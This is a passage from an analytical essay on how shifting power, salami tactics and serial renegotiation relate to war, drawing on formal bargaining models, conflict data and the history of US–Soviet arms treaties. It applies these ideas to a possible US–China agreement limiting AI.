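In Krainin's model, B knows how far A will rise. If B were unsure, it would have a reason to wait. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to stay at 33 per cent or to grow by 9.5 per cent a year for twelve years, and both sides will learn which after a year. With the same cost of war and discount factor as in the twelve-round example, B would attack at once if it knew A was going to rise. When B is unsure, keeping the peace for a year and then deciding is worth about 15.9 to it, compared with 13.3 for immediate war. B therefore waits, and attacks a year later if A has begun to rise. Uncertainty delays the danger until the trend becomes clear. In an AI race, a test result or a leak about an unreleased model might reveal the trend before either country's actual power has changed much.

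The trend may also reverse. If the United States gained ten points on China one year and China won them back the next, every per-period shift would be large but the cumulative shift would not last. Powell's condition would then be the more useful warning. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, drop both the fixed schedule and the limit to two sides by modeling any number of countries whose military strength varies partly at random. That is closer to the situation of a US–China agreement, where either government might also worry about what a third country's laboratories could do while the United States and China held back.

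The assumption that a fight settles everything fits AI worst. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard argument never explains how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the fight. They model war as a series of battles in which the sides can settle along the way, and find that the desire for peace creates a commitment problem of its own. A side known to be eager to settle cannot convincingly threaten a long fight, so a rival expects to lose less by attacking it.

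A side facing a long decline may be tempted to sabotage its rival even if that only delays the rival's progress. In the twelve-round example, delaying A by two rounds at the start would gain B about 0.9, nearly a full round's benefits. B would be willing to sabotage A if it lost less than that by doing so. A could not offer B anything more to hold off, because B would already be receiving everything there was to divide in those early rounds. Two rounds later, A would be about to start the same climb, and B would have the same reason to sabotage it again.

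## Formal models and conflict data: taking a little at a time

In most of the models so far, A's power grows on its own, and the two sides bargain over the consequences. But sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, so a side that gains some of it today can demand more tomorrow. That side can then bring about its own rise through a series of small gains.

The phrase "salami tactics" dates to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his rivals to slice away ever larger parts of their own party. The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. In a passage quoted in *Salami Tactics* (2021), he describes an intruder who starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and gradually goes further, avoiding the sudden challenge that would bring a determined response.

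After a fait accompli, the defender rather than the intruder would have to start any fight, and it would be over something minor. The same will be true of the next gain. The defender also cannot easily give up one place and then take a stand at the next. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then attacking in full force when it reaches for Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", he jokes, because by giving up California the United States had practically told them that they could have Texas too.

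### When each concession strengthens the rival

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this as a game between two states, A and B. In each round, A announces a new border, and B either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. A's odds of winning depend on how much land it held in the previous round, so B can resist a new border at the old odds, but its odds worsen if it waits.

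Suppose that each side holds half the land, that A's chance of winning a war always equals its share of the land, and that war would cost each side 1, the total benefits from the land in one round. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, fighting now is worth 4 to B. If A takes one percentage point of the land, B receives 0.49 this round and can still fight next round, an option worth 3.51 today. The total is also 4, so B accepts the loss. If A took ten points at once, accepting the loss would be worth only 3.1, and B would fight. The largest share of the land that B will let A take in one round is c(1 − δ)², where c is B's cost of war.

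The next round is much the same, except that B starts with one point less. After forty rounds B holds a tenth of the land and fighting is worth nothing to it, so it cannot threaten war. In Fearon's model the process ends with B's elimination. B foresees all of this and is not making a mistake, because the whole sequence is worth 4 to it, the same as an immediate war. A keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

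If land had no effect on military power, A would take ten points immediately and then stop. Because land does affect it, B fears later demands and concedes less at a time. A therefore needs ten rounds to gain ten points, but it then keeps taking more. Bargaining more often doesn't slow the loss. If the rounds in the example were years, switching to monthly rounds would cut each slice to about 0.09 of a point, and B would still lose about 1.1 points a year.

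B can survive if its concessions add little to A's strength. If each point of land improves A's odds by only half a point, A first takes about 1.8 points, then smaller and smaller slices until the border settles with A holding 70 per cent. If each point of land improves the gaining side's odds by more than a point, whichever side starts clearly ahead usually ends up with nearly everything. The outcome of step-by-step renegotiation therefore depends heavily on how much each adjustment strengthens the side that gains from it.

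All this assumes that A's power rises smoothly with what it gains. Fearon's equivalent of Powell's mountain pass is a river between two states, where a foothold on the far bank allows a rapid conquest. Suppose A holds the half of the land on its own side and has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war because it is better at turning resources into military power. Any foothold across the river would raise that chance to 100 per cent. With the same costs and discount factor as before, A expects 6 from a war and 5 from living with the present border, so it demands more. B expects 2 from a war. If B gives up even a narrow strip of its bank, it keeps about 0.5 this round and stands to lose everything in the next, so it fights. Both would do better than by fighting if they could split the land permanently 65 to 35, which would be worth 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B, but A cannot commit to stopping there.

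If the odds had been even, A would have expected only 4 from fighting and would have left the border where it was, so the river alone would not have caused the war. Fearon concludes that such jumps lead to war when each side's power is already moderately out of proportion to what it holds.

### Paying in instalments

A weaker side can also buy peace with money or other benefits. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, show why it should spread the payments out. Suppose that a war would be worth 3 to A and would cost B 5. If B makes a single payment of 4, A can keep it and threaten war again. If B instead pays 0.35 a year indefinitely, the payments are together worth 3.5 to A at a discount factor of 0.9, and A loses the remaining ones if it attacks. Right after a payment, those remaining are still worth 3.15 to A, slightly more than a war.

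In the earlier case, immediate compensation looked better because the paying side was about to grow stronger, which made its promises doubtful. Here the recipient might attack, and future payments give it a reason not to.

A stream of payments can keep the peace even if it makes A stronger. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, victory would bring A 1 a year if B had been paying nothing, and almost 2 a year if B had been paying a great deal. B's payments rise and level off at about 1.62 a year. B also keeps all the gains from avoiding war, whereas in Fearon's game they go to A. This is probably because B sets the payments in Schwarz and Sonin's example, while A sets the border in Fearon's game.

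That result assumes that each extra unit B pays hurts it equally. If B is risk-averse, each extra unit hurts more than the last, and B may prefer an early war to payments that keep growing. Schwarz and Sonin give an example in which a war would always bring A 2 a year more than B was then paying. Raising the payments never closes this gap, so no self-enforcing peace exists. Fearon, by contrast, finds that risk-averse states still avoid war in his game. This is probably because war in his game is a gamble that may wipe out either side, which risk-averse governments dislike, while the war in Schwarz and Sonin's example has a certain outcome.

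If A would itself lose from a war, it cannot extort anything by threatening one, because nobody expects it to follow through. It may do much better by threatening to run a small risk of war. Suppose A would lose 2 a year from a war, and firing a warning shot has a 10 per cent chance of starting one. If the shot would persuade B to resume payments of 0.5 a year, A's expected gain from firing is 0.45 a year and its expected loss is 0.2, so B has reason to take the threat seriously. The French diplomat d'Éon blackmailed Louis XV in a similar way. Publishing the king's entire secret correspondence would have ruined d'Éon as well, but a pamphlet containing a few scraps of it was enough to secure an allowance.

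### How often small seizures lead to war

The best evidence on faits accomplis comes from the political scientist Dan Altman, who has spent more than a decade collecting cases in which states seized land. He compares the tactic to grabbing a man's wallet and betting that he won't attack to get it back, rather than shooting him or demanding the wallet at gunpoint. According to *Salami Tactics*, Altman finds that since the First World War states have gained territory by grabbing it about nine times as often as by demanding it.

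Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, counts 28 island seizures since 1918, only one of which, the Falklands, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. A one-in-28 risk of war is small for a single seizure, but a state that took that risk ten times would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one war, if the risks were independent.

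However, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that the states making these seizures increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where war was less likely. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most of the cases involve small islands, rugged or thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. They therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a state tried to seize something its rival considered vital.

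Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and shows that miscalculated faits accomplis sparked many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). By 2018 nuclear powers had fought each other twice, at Zhenbao Island in 1969 and at Kargil in 1999, and Altman cites both to show why the tactic matters. Most seizures may well pass without a war, but seizures could still cause a large share of wars because attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare.

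Fearon's game assumes that states take land because it is valuable, which often seems wrong. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land explains few of these seizures since 1945. More often, those responsible wanted to be seen taking it, and many were military officers with careers to advance. Compensation equal to the land's value might not satisfy an officer who wanted a promotion.

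Altman's figures count individual seizures, so they are better evidence on whether a single seizure is safe than on whether seizures accumulate. *Salami Tactics* examines two longer sequences, the American annexation of Florida in the 1800s and 1810s and Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine two centuries later. These cases show that the tactic can work repeatedly, but we can't estimate how often it does from two selected cases.

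### What a defender can do

The obvious defence is to draw clearer lines. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, meaning an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Grey areas made it easier to gain land without provoking a war.

Clear lines can also force a rival to ask for more at once. Suppose that in Fearon's even contest land could change hands only in blocks of 20 points. B would lose at least 2 over time by giving up a block, compared with 1 by going to war, so it would fight to keep the block. A prefers half the land to a war, so it would not ask for a block. With a discount factor of 0.99, blocks of two points would be large enough to have this effect. But Fearon finds that indivisible blocks can also cause a war if A is strong enough to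 prefer fighting to the present division, because B then has no small concession to offer.

A third of the land grabs did not target a grey area, and Altman warns that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea". He often favours a tripwire, such as the Western troops stationed in West Berlin, which nobody could seize without attacking them. But deploying a tripwire can provoke the rival, and may itself amount to a fait accompli.

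Limits on a technology are harder to define than borders. Altman and Miller study threats meant to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons. These threats are probably a closer parallel to AI limits than land disputes are. A government might threaten to act if another state enriches uranium, builds a weapon or tests one. They ask how a state could exploit the weaknesses of each threshold to advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

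Firm lines are also hard to combine with regular renegotiation. Schelling argues that a commitment is useful because a government cannot easily get out of it, and that abandoning one makes the government's other commitments less believable. The United States lost some credibility this way when it let the Berlin Wall go up, even though it had never clearly promised to prevent it. Schelling also notes that an opponent's cooperation can make it easier to leave a commitment. Two governments that move a limit together may therefore lose less credibility than a government that lets its rival ignore the limit.

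Proportionate penalties give the defender an option between war and giving in. In Schwarz and Sonin's example, a manager who can only fire a worker gets just enough effort to make the worker worth keeping, while one who can also impose smaller penalties gets more effort and may never have to punish anyone. In Fearon's even contest, a one-point gain is worth 0.1 to A over time, not counting the later gains it makes possible, so a modest penalty might deter it. The defender could also respond with a matching gain of its own. Altman suggests that if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, Japan might occupy the smaller ones that were still vacant.

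Making penalties automatic would help a defender that tends to back down, but someone still has to establish that a breach occurred. *Salami Tactics* points out that an intruder can blame a patrol that lost its way or private citizens acting on their own, and arms treaties have repeatedly run into similar disputes. The intruder may also retaliate, in which case penalties could escalate the conflict without restoring what the defender lost.

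The defender can also respond on another issue, for instance by answering a seizure of land with economic sanctions. The model in *Salami Tactics* allows for this response, which is useful when the original gain is hard to reverse. Schelling described a broader form of linkage, in which a country persuades its rival that giving way in one place would discredit its promises everywhere else. He doubted that governments could create such links at will. For example, he thought the United States could not identify itself with Pakistan as closely as with Britain, however many treaties it signed. Linking too much can also weaken a defender. Schelling thought additional distant allies like Cuba would hurt Soviet deterrence, because any hedging over them would raise doubts about Soviet threats elsewhere.

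Responding to total losses instead of the latest one is a weaker defense against salami tactics than it seems. In Fearon's game, B foresees every later loss and still gives way. Suppose B announces that it will fight once it has lost five points. When A takes the fifth, the first four are gone whether or not B fights, so B again has to weigh a single point against a war. A knows this, so it has little reason to believe the announcement.

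The total is more useful as evidence of what A wants. In *Salami Tactics*, B is unsure of A's intentions, and it retaliates if the influence it expects to save, now and in the future, outweighs the losses from retaliating. One trespass may be an accident, but after five in the same direction, a sixth looks likely and B has a better reason to resist. A will probably insist each time that its aims are limited. B can also use the running total to see that it is approaching a point like Fearon's river, where the next step would hurt it far more than the earlier ones did. B's threat to fight at that point is much easier to believe than a threat to fight over an earlier step, provided that both sides know where the point is.

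## Statistical evidence on power shifts and war

Powell and Krainin disagree about whether a slow decline is safe. One way to test their views is to look at how quickly power has shifted between real rivals. Powell measured yearly changes between great powers from 1816 to 1990 using data from the Correlates of War project, which scores countries on their population, industry and armed forces. According to Krainin, the largest change in a single year was 6.8 per cent. Among pairs of great powers that were not at war, the change exceeded 5 per cent in only 0.73 per cent of cases.

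These figures support Powell's doubt that ordinary growth shifts power fast enough to cause war. If we treat the percentages as changes in the chance of winning, even a jump of 6.8 points would guarantee a war between very patient states only if the war would destroy less than about 6.4 per cent of the benefits. A war between great powers would surely destroy more.

Krainin argues that the same figures are a reason to look further ahead, because a condition that covers only one year could hardly ever explain a great-power war. In the earlier case, A starts with a one-in-three chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. A gain of two percentage points a year, well within Powell's range, makes war certain if it will last 13 years and both sides are almost perfectly patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to last 19 years. With a discount factor of 0.96, two points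 a year is never enough, and A would have to gain more than five points a year for 13 years. Great powers at peace have rarely gained that much even in a single year. Powell's count therefore can't settle the argument, which depends on how patient governments are and how long they expect a trend to last.

Both readings also assume that a country's share of recorded resources resembles its chance of winning, and it may not. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, predicts how military disputes end barely better than random guessing. They built a far better predictor from the same underlying data, so the problem is mostly how researchers usually combine the data. The size of a normal shift also depends on the measure used. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online course text, puts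 the average yearly shift at about 0.08 and the median at 0.05 for politically relevant pairs of states between 1816 and 2010. A yearly change of 0.05 is therefore ordinary on its scale, though that scale differs from Powell's.

### Fast and slow transitions

The speed of past power shifts does not by itself show whether faster shifts led to more wars. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow 1992) gives a reason to expect that they led to fewer. In its model, a rising state is generally more willing to fight when it is growing slowly, because a fast-growing state can expect much better odds if it waits. A rising state is also more willing to fight when it dislikes the status quo or expects war to do it little harm. This willingness need not lead to war. In Powell's game, small concessions from its rival are enough to satisfy a rising state that would rather fight now than later.

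Kim and Morrow also make an argument very close to the hopeful view of serial renegotiation. They argue that states press for changes whenever they expect to gain from doing so, and that a rival that sees the shift coming will grant those changes along the way, so grievances should never build up into a major war. In their account, power transitions precede major wars only because the transitions cause small wars that outsiders then join, as happened after Austria declared war on Serbia in 1914. The argument's weakness is that it relies on foresight to prevent war, while both sides in Krainin's game also foresee the whole shift and still fight.

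In the broadest test of speed, however, Fogg (2009) finds that war is more likely when relative power changes faster. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, an MIT master's thesis, covers nearly every pair of states between 1821 and 2001, with more than 571,000 observations. Fogg suggests that a closing window of opportunity hurries leaders into avoidable wars.

This result seems to favor gradual progress, with two caveats. Most pairs of states have little to fight about (Fogg's example is Nicaragua and Madagascar), so the half a million observations contain far less information about great powers than you would expect from a sample that large. A fast shift may also be the result of a decision to fight rather than its cause, because a country preparing for war enlarges its army and arms budget, which raises its capability score.

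Fogg raises the further problem that a slow transition keeps two rivals close to equality for longer and gives them more chances to go to war. Suppose a fast transition lasts five years with a 2 per cent risk of war each year, while a slow one lasts twenty years with a 1 per cent risk each year. The slow transition is safer in any given year, but its total risk is about 18 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the fast one. Two governments deciding whether to slow AI down would care about the total risk.

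### What leaders expect

Fogg measures how power actually changed, but the theory is about leaders who fear future changes. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to address this by building a statistical model to forecast states' future power and using it to estimate each state's expected chance of winning a later war. When one state's expected chance rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

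Bell and Johnson's result is probably the best statistical support for the idea that commitment problems cause wars. But it concerns how strong a rival is going to be, and a rival can reach the same strength in one jump or in ten steps, so the result fits Krainin's account at least as well as Powell's. The forecasts are also only a substitute for what leaders believed. A model fitted to two centuries of data can give a reasonable estimate of a country's future steel output or army, but leaders trying to predict the effects of AI have no comparable record.

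Speed may still matter because a slower decline gives a state more time to respond without going to war, which most of the bargaining models leave out. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, treats the expected rate of decline as one of several influences on leaders, along with how far behind they expect to end up and how good their chances are today. He points out that a declining state can look for allies or try to revive its economy instead of attacking, and that economic revival works better over the long term. A government that expects to fall behind in AI over ten years could build power stations and train engineers, but it would not have time to do so if it expected to fall behind within months. If gradual progress makes war less likely, this extra time may explain the effect as much as the small size of each step does.

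### Twelve shifts between great powers

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) examines twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945. In each pair, the weaker state's economy grew or shrank by at least 20 per cent relative to its rival's over about a decade, and military planners in the declining state saw the other as their main enemy in the region. Ten of the twelve pairs went to war. The declining state attacked first in six of those ten cases and the rising state in four.

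Ten out of twelve is a high proportion, especially for shifts this slow. A country whose economy grew from 60 to 72 per cent of the size of its rival's would just qualify for the sample, but its share of their combined output would rise by only about four percentage points, far below the 25-point threshold in the earlier examples. Either there was some other cause, or economic output doesn't capture the shifts that mattered. German rearmament in the 1930s, for instance, changed the military balance much faster than the economic one.

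The ten wars also come from only four separate conflicts, because four of the pairs fought each other in the First World War and another four in the Second. Every pair had a large shift in power and most were already enemies, so we can't use Lee's cases to estimate how often similar rivals fought when power was stable.

Lee's own theory is that the declining state's military strategy explains whether a power shift leads to war. A manoeuvre strategy aims to win quickly by striking at a weak point, as Germany did when it attacked France through the Ardennes in 1940. An attrition strategy wears the enemy down in a long and expensive fight. In all five cases where the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, it started a war. Lee expected peace where the declining state had only an attrition strategy, but five of those seven cases also ended in war. The theory still predicts seven cases correctly,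 compared with between two and four for the three rival theories he tests.

The successful half fits the bargaining models well. A quick victory destroys less, which narrows the bargaining range. The plan also depends on secrecy, so the rising state underestimates its rival and offers too little. The plan will eventually stop working, because a growing rival will have enough troops to cover its weak points. A modest change in resources can then cause a large fall in the declining state's chance of winning. A plan to sabotage a rival's AI projects through an undiscovered software flaw would have all of these features, and the rival could end its usefulness at any time by fixing the flaw.

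States that already want war may go looking for a clever plan. Lee replies that wanting a better plan isn't enough to get one, since Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914 with an attrition strategy. That is a fair point, but it rests on a single case. It can also be hard to say which side was declining. Lee classes Japan as the declining state before it attacked Russia in 1904, because Russia's economy was growing faster, but Levy describes Japan as a rising power that may have feared the completion of Russia's railway in Manchuria. Levy also suggests that France and Prussia may each have feared the other's growing strength before the war of 1870. The United States and China could easily disagree in the same way about which of them AI was helping more.

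### Britain and the United States

One of Lee's two peaceful cases is Britain's adjustment to the rise of the United States between 1860 and 1914, which included something very like serial renegotiation. In 1850 the two countries had agreed that neither would have exclusive control of a canal across Central America. By 1901 the United States was far stronger, and a new treaty let it build and run a canal alone. Britain thereby gave up a right that it could no longer easily defend.

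Britain also faced the rise of Germany over part of the same period, and the difference in outcome is hard to explain with any theory in Lee's study. He codes the two cases identically. Britain had an attrition strategy and no marked military superiority over either rival, conditions favoured the defender, and both rivals caught up with it economically. Yet Britain went to war with Germany in 1914 and stayed at peace with the United States.

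Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, offers an explanation based on political systems. He found that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger, and that democracies chose their response according to the challenger's type of government. This would help explain why Britain accommodated the United States and not Germany, but it would make the American case a poor guide to relations between the United States and China. Geography may have mattered as much. The United States was an ocean away, whereas Germany was building a battle fleet across the North Sea, and Britain had good reason not to make enemies of both.

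### Wars that never happened

Bargains that prevent war are hard to detect in statistical data on wars. *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst 2010) describes how West Germany reassured France between 1949 and 1955 and gained permission to rearm within limits. In the data, those years look like any other years of peace between the two countries. The limits also slowed West Germany's military growth, so a researcher could easily credit the peace to a slow shift in power when the deal had produced both. Other states may have held back from arming because they feared an attack, and their restraint would be just as hard to detect.

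Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* shows that differences in capability between states barely change over time, largely because neighbouring states tend to form in the same period and develop in similar ways. Countries of roughly equal strength may therefore fight more often because of where and when they became states, rather than because one was overtaking the other.

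Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides how far power will shift. Abbink and colleagues also found fewer preventive wars in their bargaining game when the players could communicate or dealt with each other repeatedly. This is mildly encouraging for governments that meet often, though the players had much less at stake than governments do.

Nuclear weapons make the older record a doubtful guide to the United States and China. Lee left out two large shifts after 1945 for this reason. The United States declined relative to the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1961, and the Soviet Union declined relative to the United States from 1970 to 1985, but neither shift led to a direct war between them. Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who judged the chance of preventive war to have been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age. Betts thought that pre-emption,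 striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent, was considerably more likely.

If that is right, counting wars would miss most of the ways an AI agreement could fail, because these datasets would record a year of cheating or sabotage as a year of peace. The Correlates of War index would also be slow to reflect a lead in AI. It is based on soldiers, military spending, total population, urban population, iron and steel, and energy use, so the earliest sign of a breakthrough might be data centres' electricity consumption. In Powell's data, the balance between two great powers never moved by more than 6.8 per cent in a year, so the historical record offers little guidance on how governments would react if AI moved it by 20 per cent in a year.

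## Case history: arms treaties from SALT I to New START

Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed seven agreements limiting their nuclear missiles and bombers, and one limiting missile defences. No other rivals have bargained so often over their most powerful weapons, and the series is the best-known example of step-by-step renegotiation. Most of the agreements cover strategic weapons, meaning those that can reach the other country's homeland.

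| Agreement and year of signature | What it counted | Limit for each side | Planned duration | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile-defence sites and interceptors | 2 sites with 100 interceptors each | Unlimited | 1972–2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | US 1,054 on land, 710 at sea; USSR 1,618 and 950 | 5 years | 1972–77 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | To the end of 1985 | Never |
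| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | None | Unlimited | 1988–2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads, by a fixed number for each type of missile or bomber | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 15 years | 1994–2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Warheads | 3,000–3,500, with no multiple warheads on land-based missiles | As long as START I | Never |
| SORT, 2002 | Deployed warheads, as each side defined them | 1,700–2,200 | To the end of 2012 | 2003–11 |
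| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads and launchers | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | 10 years, plus 5 | 2011–26 |

Two of the eight agreements never entered into force, and the United States withdrew from two others. Russia suspended its participation in the last one, New START, three years before it expired.

### What satellites could count

The first two agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both in May 1972. By then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. The American total had not changed since 1967, while the Soviet Union added about 200 a year during the talks, according to Russian Life (2007).

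The Interim Agreement stopped both sides from starting new land-based launchers. They could finish the ones they were already building, which gave the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618 and the United States 1,054. They could also add submarine launchers, up to the limits in the table, if they scrapped an equal number of older launchers. The United States accepted the lower totals because its missiles were more accurate and carried more warheads, according to *SALT II*, the official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

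Launchers were a convenient unit because each side could count them by satellite. Satellites could photograph a silo or a submarine in a shipyard, but the photographs didn't show how many warheads a missile carried. No inspectors visited, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

The official text and narrative of the *Interim Agreement*, republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), show that the two governments left some terms unsettled. The agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the negotiators could not agree on a definition, so the American delegation announced its own. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger than that definition allowed, without breaking any term it had accepted. This resembles Altman's grey areas in land disputes.

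The anti-ballistic missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend its capital and one missile field. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would have a reason to build more, so limiting defences made limits on missiles easier to accept. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the American delegation warned that the United States would have grounds to leave if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They did not reach a new treaty in that time, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for another 25 years.

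### How warheads multiplied under a launcher limit

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States deployed the Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970 and the submarine-launched Poseidon, with up to 14, in 1971 (Green and Long, *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, Stimson Center). Neither missile needed a new launcher. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, says that Minuteman III would raise the land-based force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100, and that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers. The 31 submarines that received Poseidon had 16 launch tubes each, so a typical load of ten warheads per missile put nearly 5,000 warheads in 496 tubes.

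The next table shows what happened to both arsenals. The figures up to 1981 are Pentagon estimates, which Norris and Cochran (1997) reprint in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. Those for 1990 come from an earlier paper, Norris and Cochran's *Making A Virtue of Necessity* (1990), and those for 2010 from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Far Is Down?*

| Date | US strategic warheads | Soviet or Russian strategic warheads |
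|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 (SALT I) | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Start of 1979 (SALT II) | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| Start of 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Mid-1990 (before START I) | 12,000 | 11,300 |
| About 2010 (New START) | 1,900 | 2,600 |

Norris and Cochran count more bomber weapons than the Pentagon did, so part of the rise after 1981 comes from the change in counting method. But even by their count alone, the two sides' combined total rose from about 10,000 warheads in 1972 to 23,300 in 1990.

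MIRVs also increased the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 silos, leaving its victim with 500 missiles and itself with none. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. In Powell's model, a large first-strike advantage can break a bargain even when neither side is gaining power relative to the other. Submarines limited the danger, because an attacker could not find them all.

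The negotiators deliberately left MIRVs out of SALT I. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the talks were due to open in the autumn of 1968 but began about a year later, and in the meantime the United States successfully tested MIRVs, roughly five years before the Soviet Union did. A ban would then have meant giving up that lead. Michael Krepon argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that verification was not the main obstacle. A committee of advisers had told the Nixon administration that the United States could monitor a ban on flight tests without sending inspectors. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that MIRVs were also left out because they were the only funded offensive programme that could answer the Soviet build-up.

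In 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon doesn't believe him, because everyone involved could foresee that warhead numbers would soar. Nixon and Kissinger may have understood the long-term consequences and thought a few years' advantage was worth them.

The American advantage did not last. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so they could carry more or heavier warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered the technology. By June 1979 the Soviet Union had 608 land-based launchers and 144 submarine launchers for MIRVed missiles. SALT I had balanced a Soviet lead in launchers against an American lead in technology, and the Soviet Union was well on its way to having both. The agreement was meant to last five years, and it stayed roughly fair for about that long.

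A cap on the compute used to train AI models could go out of date in the same way. If developers learned to get much more capability from the same compute, both countries could obey the cap while the capability it was meant to limit kept growing.

### From launchers to warheads

The two governments began work on a replacement in November 1972. Two years later, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could have 2,400 launchers and bombers, up to 1,320 of them with MIRVs. Turning this outline into a treaty took another four and a half years. Most of the delay came from two weapons that did not fit the outline, American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire. President Carter also proposed much deeper cuts in March 1977, which the Soviet Union rejected as a departure from what it had agreed with Ford.

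Under SALT II, once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. Each side could watch the other's tests and pick up the missiles' radio signals, so neither had to look inside a missile. The treaty also banned adding warheads to existing types of land-based missile. The negotiators put the hardest questions, such as mobile missiles and long-range cruise missiles on ships, into a protocol that would expire at the end of 1981, four years before the treaty itself. A third part of the agreement listed goals for the next round of talks, according to the official narrative of SALT II, also republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

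SALT II left both sides room to add weapons. It allowed each side 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, and the Soviet Union had 752, so the Soviets could have added about 60 per cent more. But they would have had to scrap roughly 250 older launchers and bombers to meet the overall ceiling. American forces were below the limits and could have grown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*.

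The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further but covered a narrower set of weapons. Since SALT II, the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, and the United States had responded by deploying missiles in Western Europe. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to end that contest. The two sides agreed to destroy the whole class, nearly 2,700 missiles, and for the first time they let each other's inspectors watch. A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit because finding a single banned missile proves a violation.

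The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), negotiated from 1982 to 1991, finally limited strategic warheads. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check that no missile carried more. The rules for bombers were much looser. Norris and Cochran explain that under the 1990 draft, a bomber with 24 bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, and a B-52 with up to 20 cruise missiles counted as ten. They therefore expected a limit of 6,000 to leave the United States with about 9,000 warheads and the Soviet Union with about 7,000. The US Navy also wanted to count its newest submarine missile as carrying six warheads instead of eight.

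The Soviet Union dissolved five months after Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I. In early 1993, Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin agreed in START II to halve the limit on warheads and to remove MIRVs from all land-based missiles, which would have reversed the worst effect of SALT I. Removing MIRVs would have been harder on Russia, which kept most of its warheads on these multiple-warhead missiles. It would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to reach the permitted total, at a time when it could hardly pay its soldiers.

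By 2002 President George W. Bush no longer wanted long, detailed treaties with Russia. He had already announced that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) set the same range for both countries. The treaty had no inspections of its own and no common rule for what counted as a deployed warhead. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

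START I's inspections ended when the treaty expired in December 2009. New START restored inspections in 2011 and counted warheads more exactly. Inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, so a missile built for eight could count as four if it carried four, though each bomber counted as one warhead regardless of how many it carried. The treaty also limited each side to 800 launchers, including those not in use, to make it harder to add weapons quickly.

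### Limits without a treaty in force

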